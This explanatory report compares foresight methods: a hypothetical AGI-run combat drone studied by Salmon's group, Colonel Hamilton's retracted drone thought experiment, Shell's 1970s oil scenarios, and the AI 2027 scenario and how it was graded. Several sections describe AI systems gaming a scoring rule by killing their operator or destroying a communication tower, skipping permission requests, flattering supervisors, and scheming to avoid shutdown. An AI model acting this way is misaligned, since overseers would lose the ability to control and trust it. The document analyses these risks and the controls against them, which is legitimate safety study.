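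The last proposal on the list, explainable situation awareness, is the most original. It would help with accidental failures, such as a display that leaves out a planned road closure. But the controllers would still face the free-flight dilemma of when to step in.

The proposal offers much less protection if MILTON is concealing something, because MILTON would supply the information for the display. The controllers would need other evidence, such as hospital records, police reports or cameras that MILTON can't alter. Police reports alone wouldn't be enough, since the researchers note that police often collect crash data for legal purposes and not to prevent crashes. In the task network, the human supervisors have no direct link from road monitoring. Designers could add one that bypasses MILTON before the system is built.

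## A combat aircraft system run by a general AI

Salmon and colleagues, who imagined MILTON, also imagined a combat aircraft system run by an AGI in *When tomorrow comes* (2024). Their broken-links analysis of the roads looked for harm from missing information, but a machine can have all the information it needs and still pursue the wrong goal. For the aircraft, they combined that method with broken-nodes analysis, which examines what happens when part of a system is missing or does its job badly. They identified five categories of risk and concluded that conventional safety management had never dealt with two of them.

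### An armed aircraft with nobody on board

The imagined system is an uncrewed combat aerial vehicle, an armed aircraft with no pilot on board. Salmon calls it "The Executor" in *Paul Matthew Salmon*, a profile for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology.

The University of the Sunshine Coast's project page, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, describes an AGI as a system that could do every intellectual task people can do, improve itself, and take on tasks it wasn't designed for. The researchers expected such systems by 2050. Many definitions of AGI don't require self-improvement, but including it affects the results, because an aircraft that can't improve itself is much less likely to become more capable than the people in charge of it.

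The drones that air forces are now developing are less independent than an aircraft run by a general AI would be. According to the Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025), the United States Air Force is designing its semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. People who operate today's drones could check the familiar parts of a description of an imagined one, such as how long it takes to confirm a target, but nobody has the experience to check how an aircraft would behave after improving itself.

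The risks of such a system depend heavily on who commands it and what it may decide alone. An aircraft that chooses its own route but waits for permission to fire can fail in different ways from one that also chooses its targets.

### Breaking a node

A node is a single entry in an abstraction hierarchy, such as a purpose, a function or a piece of equipment. In a broken-nodes analysis, the analyst supposes that one node is missing or badly fulfilled, follows the lines from it to see which other nodes would be affected, and records the possible harms. The analyst then restores the node and breaks another.

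The lines matter because few nodes work alone. *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, which applies the same kind of hierarchy to an elite netball organisation, explains that each purpose or function is generally supported by several means on the level below, either as alternatives or in combination. Losing one radio may therefore do little harm if there is another, but losing something with no substitute can stop a whole function.

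The table gives a small invented hierarchy for an aircraft that attacks missile sites. It is much simpler than a real analysis would need.

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Protect friendly aircraft from ground missiles, within the laws of war |
| Values and priorities | Missile sites destroyed, few civilians harmed, people in control of the use of force |
| Purpose-related functions | Find sites, identify them, obtain permission to attack, attack, report |
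| Object-related processes | Sensors distinguish a launcher from a lorry, and a radio link carries requests and answers |
| Physical objects | Aircraft, sensors, weapons, radio tower, operator's console |

Suppose the analyst imagines that the radio tower breaks, so the aircraft can't get permission to attack. If its designers programmed it to go home, the missile site survives and may shoot down a friendly aircraft. If they programmed it to attack anyway, nobody checks whether the target is really a missile site. The analyst records both risks, and the designers learn that they have to decide whether destroying missile sites or checking targets matters more when the radio fails.

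The analyst can also break a node near the top, for example by supposing that people lose control of the use of force even though the tower, the console and the radio all work. The analyst then has to work out how this could happen, such as by an operator approving requests without reading them. A broken-links analysis would be less likely to reveal such a failure, because every message still arrives.

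Before they published the MILTON study, Salmon, McLean and colleagues used only broken nodes to analyse the aircraft in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022). Read, Salmon and colleagues applied three methods to the aircraft in *Summoning the demon?* (2023).

### Five kinds of risk

The 2024 paper sorts the risks into sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. One function, obtaining permission to attack, can illustrate all five. The events in the table are invented, and the descriptions of over-control and enfeeblement use the ordinary meanings of those words.

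| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The system does its job badly | The aircraft sends a blurred picture, and the operator approves an attack on a lorry |
| Goal alignment | The system pursues one goal at the expense of others | The aircraft stops asking about sites where it expects a refusal, and attacks them |
| Super-intelligence | People can no longer understand or manage the system | The aircraft's plans are so complicated that the operator can't judge what an approval will lead to |
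| Over-control | People restrict the system so tightly that it can't do its job | Three officers must approve each attack, and the missile site fires before they finish |
| Enfeeblement | People lose abilities they still need | After years of accepting the aircraft's advice, operators can't identify a target without it |

Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If the aircraft sends 40 requests in an hour, a single operator has 90 seconds for each. A commander worried about goal alignment might ask three officers to consider every request in turn. Each officer could still spend 90 seconds on a request, but the aircraft would wait four and a half minutes for an answer. The extra checks might catch some bad attacks, but they could also delay an urgent one.

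In both earlier papers, the researchers concluded that the most critical risks come from an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or from one so intelligent that humans can no longer manage it, rather than from poor performance. The same eight people wrote all three papers about the same imagined aircraft, so the repeated conclusion is one group's judgement.

The method may also have influenced that judgement. A hierarchy lists competing priorities side by side, so an analyst who breaks them one at a time will easily think of cases in which the AGI sacrifices one to achieve another. This is an advantage over broken links, but it doesn't show that such cases would be common.

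The risk of super-intelligence is harder to find by breaking nodes, because removing a node takes an ability away from the system, while a superintelligent aircraft would have more ability than its operators could follow. The researchers' description of AGI already included self-improvement, so they had assumed part of this risk before the analysis began. The danger could still be real, but the assumption isn't evidence of how likely it is.

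### A thought experiment that became news

In May 2023, seven months after the first aircraft paper, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a similar story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, he described a simulated drone that earned points by destroying missile sites, although a human operator had the final say. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for this, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

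The Society published his remarks, and people shared them online as news of a real test. On 2 June the Society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that such a test had taken place.

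Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that the event occurred as Hamilton first described it. Full Fact could not verify every simulation the Air Force had run, or find out who devised the thought experiment. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

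The story was easy to believe because Hamilton told it in the past tense and described a failure, a repair and a second failure, much as an engineer would report a test. The free-flight researchers had also written about imaginary incidents as though they had happened, but they gave their mock investigation reports to people who were there to discuss a future system, a context that people who read Hamilton's remarks online did not have.

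Even a writer who knows about the correction can describe the drone as if it existed. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) begins with the drone story and explains that it was hypothetical, but soon afterwards gives "the uncontrollable USAF AI drone system" as an example of an event at the end of a causal chain.

Hamilton maintained that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Simple arithmetic shows what he meant. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them:

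- A drone that obeys scores 6 × 10 = 60.
- A drone that kills the operator and attacks every site scores 10 × 10 = 100.
- With a 50-point penalty for killing the operator, that drone scores 100 − 50 = 50, so it would do better to obey.
- A drone that destroys the tower instead pays no penalty and scores 100.

This is a good argument against such a scoring rule. But for a real drone to behave this way, its software would have to connect the refusals with the operator or the tower, and it would have to be able to aim weapons at them. The War Zone asked why anyone would merely deduct points for attacking friendly forces when geofencing, which limits where a drone can operate, might prevent such attacks. Unlike the thought experiment, an actual experiment could show whether learning software discovers the trick at all and which precautions stop it.

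The story also doesn't confirm the findings of Salmon's group, because both accounts are about invented aircraft. The group can't have taken the idea from Hamilton, since their first paper came out before he spoke. But AI researchers had for years been discussing software that finds unintended ways to reach its goals. Hamilton and Salmon's group could each have drawn on those discussions and imagined similar failures without observing one.

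### Are two of the categories new?

An organisation's safety management system is the set of procedures it uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and check that precautions work. Salmon and colleagues claim that such systems have not had to deal with goal alignment and super-intelligence risks before.

AI researchers already knew about the problem of goal alignment. Kilian cites work on it from 2016 onwards and notes that researchers had seen limited versions of it in games. The claim that the problem was new therefore makes sense only if it is about safety managers in industries such as aviation and defence.

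Safety managers are familiar with conflicts between goals, such as the one between the pilots' safety and the frigate crew's in the Royal Navy exercise. They also know that people get around precautions, for instance by propping open a fire door, but they have rarely had to consider equipment that searches for ways around them. Rules for capable employees may be a better model than rules for machinery. A bank can stop traders from approving their own records whether or not it trusts them, and an air force could likewise stop an AGI from approving its own targets.

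The claim is stronger for superintelligence. An inspector normally has to understand a hazard well enough to judge whether the precautions will work. If nobody can follow the aircraft's plans, the inspector can't make that judgement, and more frequent inspections won't help. However, no organisation has had a superintelligent machine to manage, so it is unsurprising that safety managers have not encountered this risk.

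Older safety engineering methods may still be useful. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on two established methods that treat accidents as failures to control a system's behaviour. An analyst using them might ask what would happen if an operator's order to stop came too late, or if the aircraft received it but did not act on it. The paper presents a framework to help safety practitioners find causes of lost control that are specific to AI. It suggests that the profession can extend its existing tools, but it also supports Salmon's view that AI requires some additions.

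The same authors point out that researchers use "loss of control" for very different events. Some mean a powerful AI suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory, while others mean people gradually coming to depend on AI until they have little power left. Enfeeblement in the aircraft study is closer to the gradual version. Salmon's group does not present it as a new risk. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already warned in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that operators who only watch a machine lose the skills they need when it fails.

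### Developers, the AGI and everyone else

Salmon and colleagues expect existing defence design processes to manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks. For example, an engineer can test whether a sensor confuses lorries with launchers. For the other four categories, they want new controls on AGI developers, within the AGI and in the wider system. The table takes general examples from their project page and adds an invented application to the aircraft.

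| Place | Controls proposed | How one might apply to permission to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Measures to ensure that designers and developers create safe AGI | Before delivery, an independent team tests what the aircraft does after a refusal |
| The AGI | Common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules | The aircraft's scoring rule never rewards it for avoiding a refusal |
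| The wider system | Regulation, codes of practice, operating procedures, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure | A separate lock keeps the weapons disabled until the operator enters a code |

Controls inside the AGI are hard to write, even when they are easy to name. If the developers of Hamilton's imaginary drone gave it 10 points whenever it obeyed a refusal, it would no longer gain by destroying the tower, but it could collect points by proposing absurd targets that the operator was sure to refuse. "Morals" is an even less complete proposal, since somebody would have to choose the morals and find a way to make the software follow them.

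The separate lock works whatever the aircraft's goals are, provided the aircraft can't interfere with it. It would be less useful against the other risks. A superintelligent aircraft might persuade the operator to enter the code, and an operator who had lost the ability to judge targets might enter it out of habit.

The university's project aims to design and test controls of all three kinds, but no published test results are known. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *2024 Research update* lists two products of the wider AI safety programme. One is a design lifecycle to help defence organisations design and use AI responsibly, which suggests that existing design processes had to be adapted somewhat. The other, the SECURE AI framework, contains a register of risks and specifies the controls needed to manage them. Engineers could build the controls from these specifications but would still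 have to test whether they work.

Some of that testing doesn't require an AGI. Researchers could train a simple program in a simulator with the colonel's scoring rule, then compare a points penalty with a weapons lock. A precaution that restrained the simple program might still fail to restrain a far more capable system, but if the simple program got past it, developers would have a strong reason not to rely on it.

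In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (February 2025), Salmon argued that safety controls must cover all the interactions in a system, including those between different AI technologies, and that researchers had done little work on these. No known study by Salmon's group from 2025 or 2026 applies this idea to the aircraft. Such a study would have to cover several drones, perhaps from different manufacturers, flying with the same pilot. Two drones could follow every order they received and still attack the same missile site, because each treated the next site as the other's target.

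## Shell's scenarios: imagining futures in business planning

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell tried to imagine a market in which the producing countries, no longer the oil companies, decided how much oil to sell. The machinery in this market would stay much the same, unlike the machinery on MILTON's roads. But Shell had to decide how many refineries to build years before it could know what oil would cost or how much of it people would buy.

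Shell's planners wrote scenarios, stories of how a future could unfold, with causes and consequences in order. Pierre Wack, an economist who directed this work from 1971 to 1981, explained the method in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. The first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), covers the years up to the 1973 oil crisis, and the second applies the technique to shorter-term decisions.

### Why the first scenarios failed

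From 1965, Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Company studies that looked further ahead cast doubt on this approach. They concluded that oil, long in oversupply, would soon become scarce enough for sellers to dictate terms.

Wack had already tried scenarios at Shell's French company, where planners faced large uncertainties about whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the French government would keep or relax the rules that favoured national oil companies. They combined these possibilities into four scenarios, which were of little use because each suggested an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted.

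The set of scenarios that the planners showed Shell's top managers in 1971 had the same fault. In one, existing trends continued. In another, the producing countries tripled their tax on oil. In a third, economic growth was slow, and in the last, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The managers were used to risk and would stake $50 million on exploratory drilling, but they could use geology to compare drilling sites. The scenarios gave them no basis for comparing the four futures.

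### Sorting the certain from the uncertain

Wack therefore looked for *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later.

To find such elements in the oil market, the planners studied the main countries one at a time and asked what each would want.

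| Country | What the planners found | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | After about five years, it would be pumping oil faster than companies were finding it | It would try to raise prices, and might limit production |
| Saudi Arabia | The oil companies' plans implied 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn more than the government could usefully spend | It would prefer to leave some of the oil in the ground |
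| United States | Its own oil production had peaked, its gas production was levelling off, and it had too few working nuclear plants | Most of its extra energy would have to come from imported oil |
| Japan | Its demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year | At that rate, demand would double in less than four years |

Wack's team expected the main oil exporters to supply less as the price rose, at least for some years, although a high price normally encourages sellers to supply more. Suppose a government can usefully spend $20 million a day. At $2 a barrel, it has to sell 10 million barrels a day to earn that much, but at $4 it needs to sell only 5 million. The higher price gives it a reason to sell less, which pushes the price up again.

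According to Wack, no producer had both ample oil and ample uses for the money. Indonesia had a large population and needed enormous sums, but it lacked Saudi Arabia's reserves. Other fuels couldn't fill the gap before the 1980s, even with a crash programme. By 1973, the planners regarded a steep price rise as predetermined, but they did not know when it would come, how large it would be, or how governments and companies would react.

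Shell's analysis gave good reasons to expect higher oil prices, but "predetermined" was too strong a word. Unlike floodwater, which has to run downhill, a government can decide to sell its oil for political or military reasons. Shell had also recognized in its earlier studies that something close to a lasting worldwide depression could reduce demand enough to prevent the rise.

### Three miracles

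In September 1972, the planners presented six new stories in two families. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate a price agreement. In one A story, private companies dealt with the shortage; in another, governments stepped in; in the third, nobody found a solution and an energy crisis followed.

In the B family, the world somehow had enough oil. The planners wrote these stories to show managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as usual. One required about ten years of low growth, although the economy was already recovering. Another had producers and consumers muddle through with a great deal of goodwill. The planners called the third "three miracles", because it needed all of these things to happen:

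- Explorers would find very large amounts of oil in every promising region.
- The producing countries would pump as much as consumers wanted, even if they had no use for the money.
- No war, accident or surge in demand would occur, because there would be no spare production to cover it.

Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region taken separately. If three regions all had to succeed, and success in one told you nothing about the others, the chance would be

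0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or less than 3%.

That covers only the first miracle. A manager who wanted to keep adding refineries and tankers was counting on all three, perhaps without noticing. To test an assumption with Wack's method, the planner writes the story in which the present plan succeeds, then asks managers whether they believe it.

The presentation persuaded top management to use scenarios more widely and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. It had less effect lower in the company, where Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

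For the 1973 scenarios, he therefore set out to change how managers pictured their business. The planners dropped the B family and added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. Those delays were roughly the time it took to bring a new facility into service and the time it took to pay it off. Managers could use the scenarios to estimate how much they would regret preparing too soon. Cancelling a refinery five years before growth ends loses a company some sales, while building one just before demand stalls leaves it with a plant it doesn't need.

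The planners asked each group of managers to reconsider different assumptions. They told managers in exploration and production to expect to lose most of their concessions, the rights to extract oil in other countries. They told those in refining, transport and sales that demand would grow more slowly than the economy. A year or two of normal growth would no longer make up for building too early, as it had before. National companies would have to make more of their own decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently.

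### How much did Shell gain?

The producing countries cut supplies in October 1973, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell (2013) claims that the 1973 scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. This figure comes from Shell's celebration of its own scenario work, and checking it would require estimating what the company would have done without the scenarios.

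Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives a less flattering account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. He had privately guessed $10 to $12 and writes that events proved him right. The planners correctly expected prices to rise, but even their most extreme scenario put the price far too low.

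Jefferson also quotes a Shell report from May 1973 that described a serious oil crisis and urged governments to prepare for it, though it acknowledged that this scenario was "an extreme assumption". Wack wrote twelve years later that his team had regarded the disruption as certain by the time of that report. The planners may have been more careful in a report meant for governments, or Wack may have remembered the team as more certain than it was.

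The early scenarios also encouraged a bad investment. They pointed to a larger role for nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a new type of reactor. Shell sold its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit. Any full estimate of what Shell gained from the scenarios would have to subtract this loss.

Historians disagree about whether the scenarios affected Shell's decisions. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, attributes the method's standing largely to the market for "thought leaders", experts whose personal authority reassures companies about an unknowable future. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, reports that Fosbrook doubts whether Wack's scenarios changed Shell's strategy. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism, but concludes from Wack's papers that the scenarios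 did influence the company, and from British government archives that they also affected how Edward Heath's government responded to the crisis.

Turnbull notes that others besides Shell warned governments of shortages, and Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, mentions a BP study that predicted producers would restrict supply. So the warning alone can't explain any advantage Shell had over its rivals. If the scenarios gave Shell an advantage, it was by getting managers to act.

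Andersson argues that Shell also used its scenarios to persuade its managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had an important role. This gives readers a reason to ask which futures the company preferred not to describe, though it doesn't make the oil analysis wrong. It also makes the warnings harder to test, because if governments had cut oil use in time, the crisis might have been milder and the scenarios would have looked alarmist.

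The later record is mixed too. In March 1976, Jefferson began to suspect that the Shah of Iran would fall, but only one colleague on the scenario team supported him. He describes Wack and Edward Newland, the team's other leading planner, as incorrigible optimists who paid too little attention to instability in the Middle East. The Shah fell in 1979 and the price of oil soared again. But in 1981 Jefferson used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European refining business out of expanding. In his experience, scenarios influenced the company mainly by curbing unfounded enthusiasm for heavy investment.

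Jefferson had rivals on the team and is defending his own forecasts, so his judgement of Wack should be read with some caution. But he describes particular decisions and admits that some went badly, which makes his account more useful than a claim that scenarios were worth billions. Together with Turnbull's archival work, it is fair evidence that scenarios changed what Shell did, though how much money they made or saved is still unknown.

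### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

A company's history can't show what would have happened without the scenario exercise. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a successful exercise in one organisation with a failed one in another, but the two organisations differ in many ways besides their scenarios. Experiments can address this problem by comparing similar people who do and don't use scenarios, or the same people before and after using them.

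Studies that measure only managers' confidence can't show whether scenarios improve their judgement. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that oil will cost between $3 and $5 next year. After reading three scenarios, she becomes less confident and widens her range to between $2 and $9. To find out whether her judgement has improved, a researcher would need to collect many such estimates and check whether the true figure fell inside her ranges about nine times in ten. The researcher would also need to check how wide the ranges were, since a range from nothing to a thousand dollars would always include the true price but be useless for planning.

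Paul Schoemaker's "Multiple Scenario Development" (1993) is an early study of the psychology of the method. In his experiments, people tended to become less confident in their estimates after working with scenarios, giving wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This would help people who had been overconfident, as many planners are, but it could make a well-judged estimate worse.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments with experts, whose results contradicted earlier findings. Using several scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. They favoured an investment more after considering a scenario in which it looked useful, and less after one in which it looked useless. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore has some power over which investments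 the experts will favour, which is a practical example of Andersson's point about influence.

In a newer laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested whether scenarios help people abandon a strategy that has stopped working. Participants played several rounds of a business game in which they could succeed only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The effect depended on how well the players had been doing before.

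This is closer to Wack's aim than a change in confidence, because the players acted differently. But the game rewarded changing strategy, which is not always the right decision, and Shell's investment in reactors was also a change of strategy. To learn whether scenarios improve judgement or just make people more willing to switch, researchers would also need a version of the game in which the old strategy keeps working.

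The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists how likely various political futures were, before and after they worked through detailed scenarios. Afterwards, many gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Suppose an expert first gives three mutually exclusive outcomes chances of 60%, 25% and 15%. After imagining each in detail, she raises the last two to 40% and 30% but leaves the first alone. She now takes the neglected possibilities more seriously, as a scenario planner would hope, but her numbers add up to 130%, so they can't all be right.

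Detail has this effect partly because it makes a story easier to picture, even though every added event makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

A reader who finds every step of a scenario believable may think the whole story is likely, even though it probably won't happen. Shell's planners said that their scenarios weren't predictions, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013), the Shell method is valuable for reasons other than prediction. A company can use scenarios to find weaknesses in its plans while estimating probabilities separately.

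### What a story leaves vague

A scenario and a functional model describe different parts of a future. A short scenario might read, "Iran limits its production because its reserves are falling, the price doubles, and Japan competes with Europe for the remaining oil." This describes who acts, why, and what happens next. A functional model would add how a refinery designed for Iranian oil would process a different kind, which products would run short, and who would decide which customers went without.

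A broken-nodes analysis of the refinery, starting with the loss of its usual oil, would help with those questions. But an analyst couldn't tell from the refinery's abstraction hierarchy that Iran might cut production or that a rival buyer might panic. Scenarios are a good source of such ideas.

The first wave of global scenarios, in the 1970s, included both large mathematical simulations and speculative stories, according to the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007). Shell's planners combined the two approaches to some extent. They calculated volumes and prices for their 1972 stories, and the French experiment had taught them that they needed flexible computer models to work out the consequences of each alternative quickly. The scenarios that impressed managers in 1972 drew on information about several countries' reserves, budgets and fuel supplies, information that the 1971 set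 had largely lacked.

In *Oil scenarios for long-term business planning*, Jefferson and Voudouris (2011) propose using agent-based models to join the two more closely. In such a model, software represents each company or government separately and calculates what happens as they respond to one another. A planner would have to turn "Iran raises its price" into a rule that specifies when, by how much and in response to what. If the rule doesn't produce the crisis in the story, the planner has found a gap that the written story could have hidden. The model can still be wrong, since someone has to choose the rules, but others can change a rule and see whether the crisis still occurs.

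## AI 2027: a dated scenario checked against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how AI might develop until it is far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted it to be as accurate a prediction as they could make it, whereas Shell's planners said that their scenarios weren't predictions. *AI 2027* includes figures and dates that anyone could check later. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and written a shorter AI scenario in 2021. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

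### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Each system helps build the next. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Agent-3 can do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. By September, the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and about 50 times as fast.

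OpenBrain wants its systems to be honest, but it trains them mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check their honesty only where answers are clearly right or wrong. Agent-3 learns to produce whatever looks good to its supervisors. Agent-4 schemes against the company to continue its research and avoid being shut down. The staff have little chance of catching it, because they already need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, and Agent-4 doesn't reason in words they can read.

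The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group controls an extremely powerful AI. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *Our first project*, calls this ending "utopia (sort of)".

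The scenario shows how several risks could make one another worse. The theft makes the American government more afraid of losing to China and less willing to slow down, while secrecy leaves few outsiders able to object. The scenario also describes very specific risks, such as a gap in OpenBrain's agreement to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. The agreement counts only release outside the company as deployment, so Britain has no access to the systems OpenBrain uses internally until August 2027, when the American government gives its closest allies limited use of Agent-3. Officials could check a real agreement for this gap even if they don't believe the rest of the scenario.

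### How the authors wrote it

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They wrote the race ending first, and added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies and decide what each would do next.

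Separate forecasts support the scenario, covering how much computing power companies would have, when AI would match the best programmers, how quickly it would improve after that, and what goals it might develop. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends. In the scenario, AI begins to have a large effect on its own development in 2027, and AI 2027 says this stage could go up to about five times faster or slower than described.

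Writing forwards makes the causes easy to follow, but it can also produce dates that are too early. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking four. A writer who always picks the likelier length will finish the story in ten months. The average length is

10 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) = 19 months,

and the chance that no step takes longer than a month is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

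A note was later added to AI 2027 to prevent a related misunderstanding. At publication, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades after that year but not decades before it.

### An assumption, a model and a plot

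The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. The table separates the assumption behind this from the numbers and the narrative details.

| Part | In *AI 2027* | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | AI workers speed up research even if the company has no extra computing power for experiments | AI does most of the coding, but research hardly gets faster |
| Model | Algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI in early 2026, 10 times as fast in June 2027 and about 50 times as fast in September | Measured speed-ups grow much more slowly or level off |
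| Narrative detail | Human researchers work in shifts around the clock to keep up with the AIs | A company automates its research and its staff go home at six |

If the assumption in the first row turned out to be wrong, there would be no rapid takeoff and most of the plot would no longer follow, whereas an error in the last row would leave the danger unchanged. Part of the evidence for the first assumption was a survey. According to an archive of Alexander's posts on *AI 2027*, the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but the same computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". Their answers are useful, but none of them had worked under those conditions.

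The model does allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast. The authors also attributed about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. If algorithms improve ten times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is

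(10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast,

or about five times in the scenario's rounder figures.

AI 2027 dates its later milestones by estimating how long people alone would take to get from one to the next, then dividing that time by the expected speed-up from AI. A step that would take people ten years would take six months if AI made the work 20 times as fast, but two years if AI made it only five times as fast. Any error in the speed-up therefore affects all the later dates, including December 2027 for superintelligence, an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

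### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February, the AI Futures Project graded its own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each measurable prediction a pace. If a change took twelve months instead of the six the scenario expected, the pace is 50%. Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The table gives some of the results, including one that the group judged separately from the 65%.

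| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals (judged separately) | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they averaged the scores by category to keep those seven from dominating. This gave results between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors deserve credit for preferring the less flattering approach, but another grader could reasonably have chosen a higher figure.

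A low pace doesn't always mean slow growth either. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that research uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, scored only 17% mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the uplift itself. The rate of growth contributed much less to the low score.

The authors use the pace to stretch the scenario's calendar. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the start and end would come at

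21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027, and

33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029.

The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Moving the dates is sensible if the same causes still operate, but more slowly, though it can't account for a cause that never appears.

### Later, then sooner again

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 when the scenario came out, and the end of 2029 by that August, according to a history of his forecasts by the AI Futures Project. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034 and described a delay of about three years. That figure exaggerated the change because it was measured from the authors' most likely year rather than their medians.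 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 when the scenario came out.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder when the company using it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

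In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been disappointing, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Progress alone therefore can't explain the rise.

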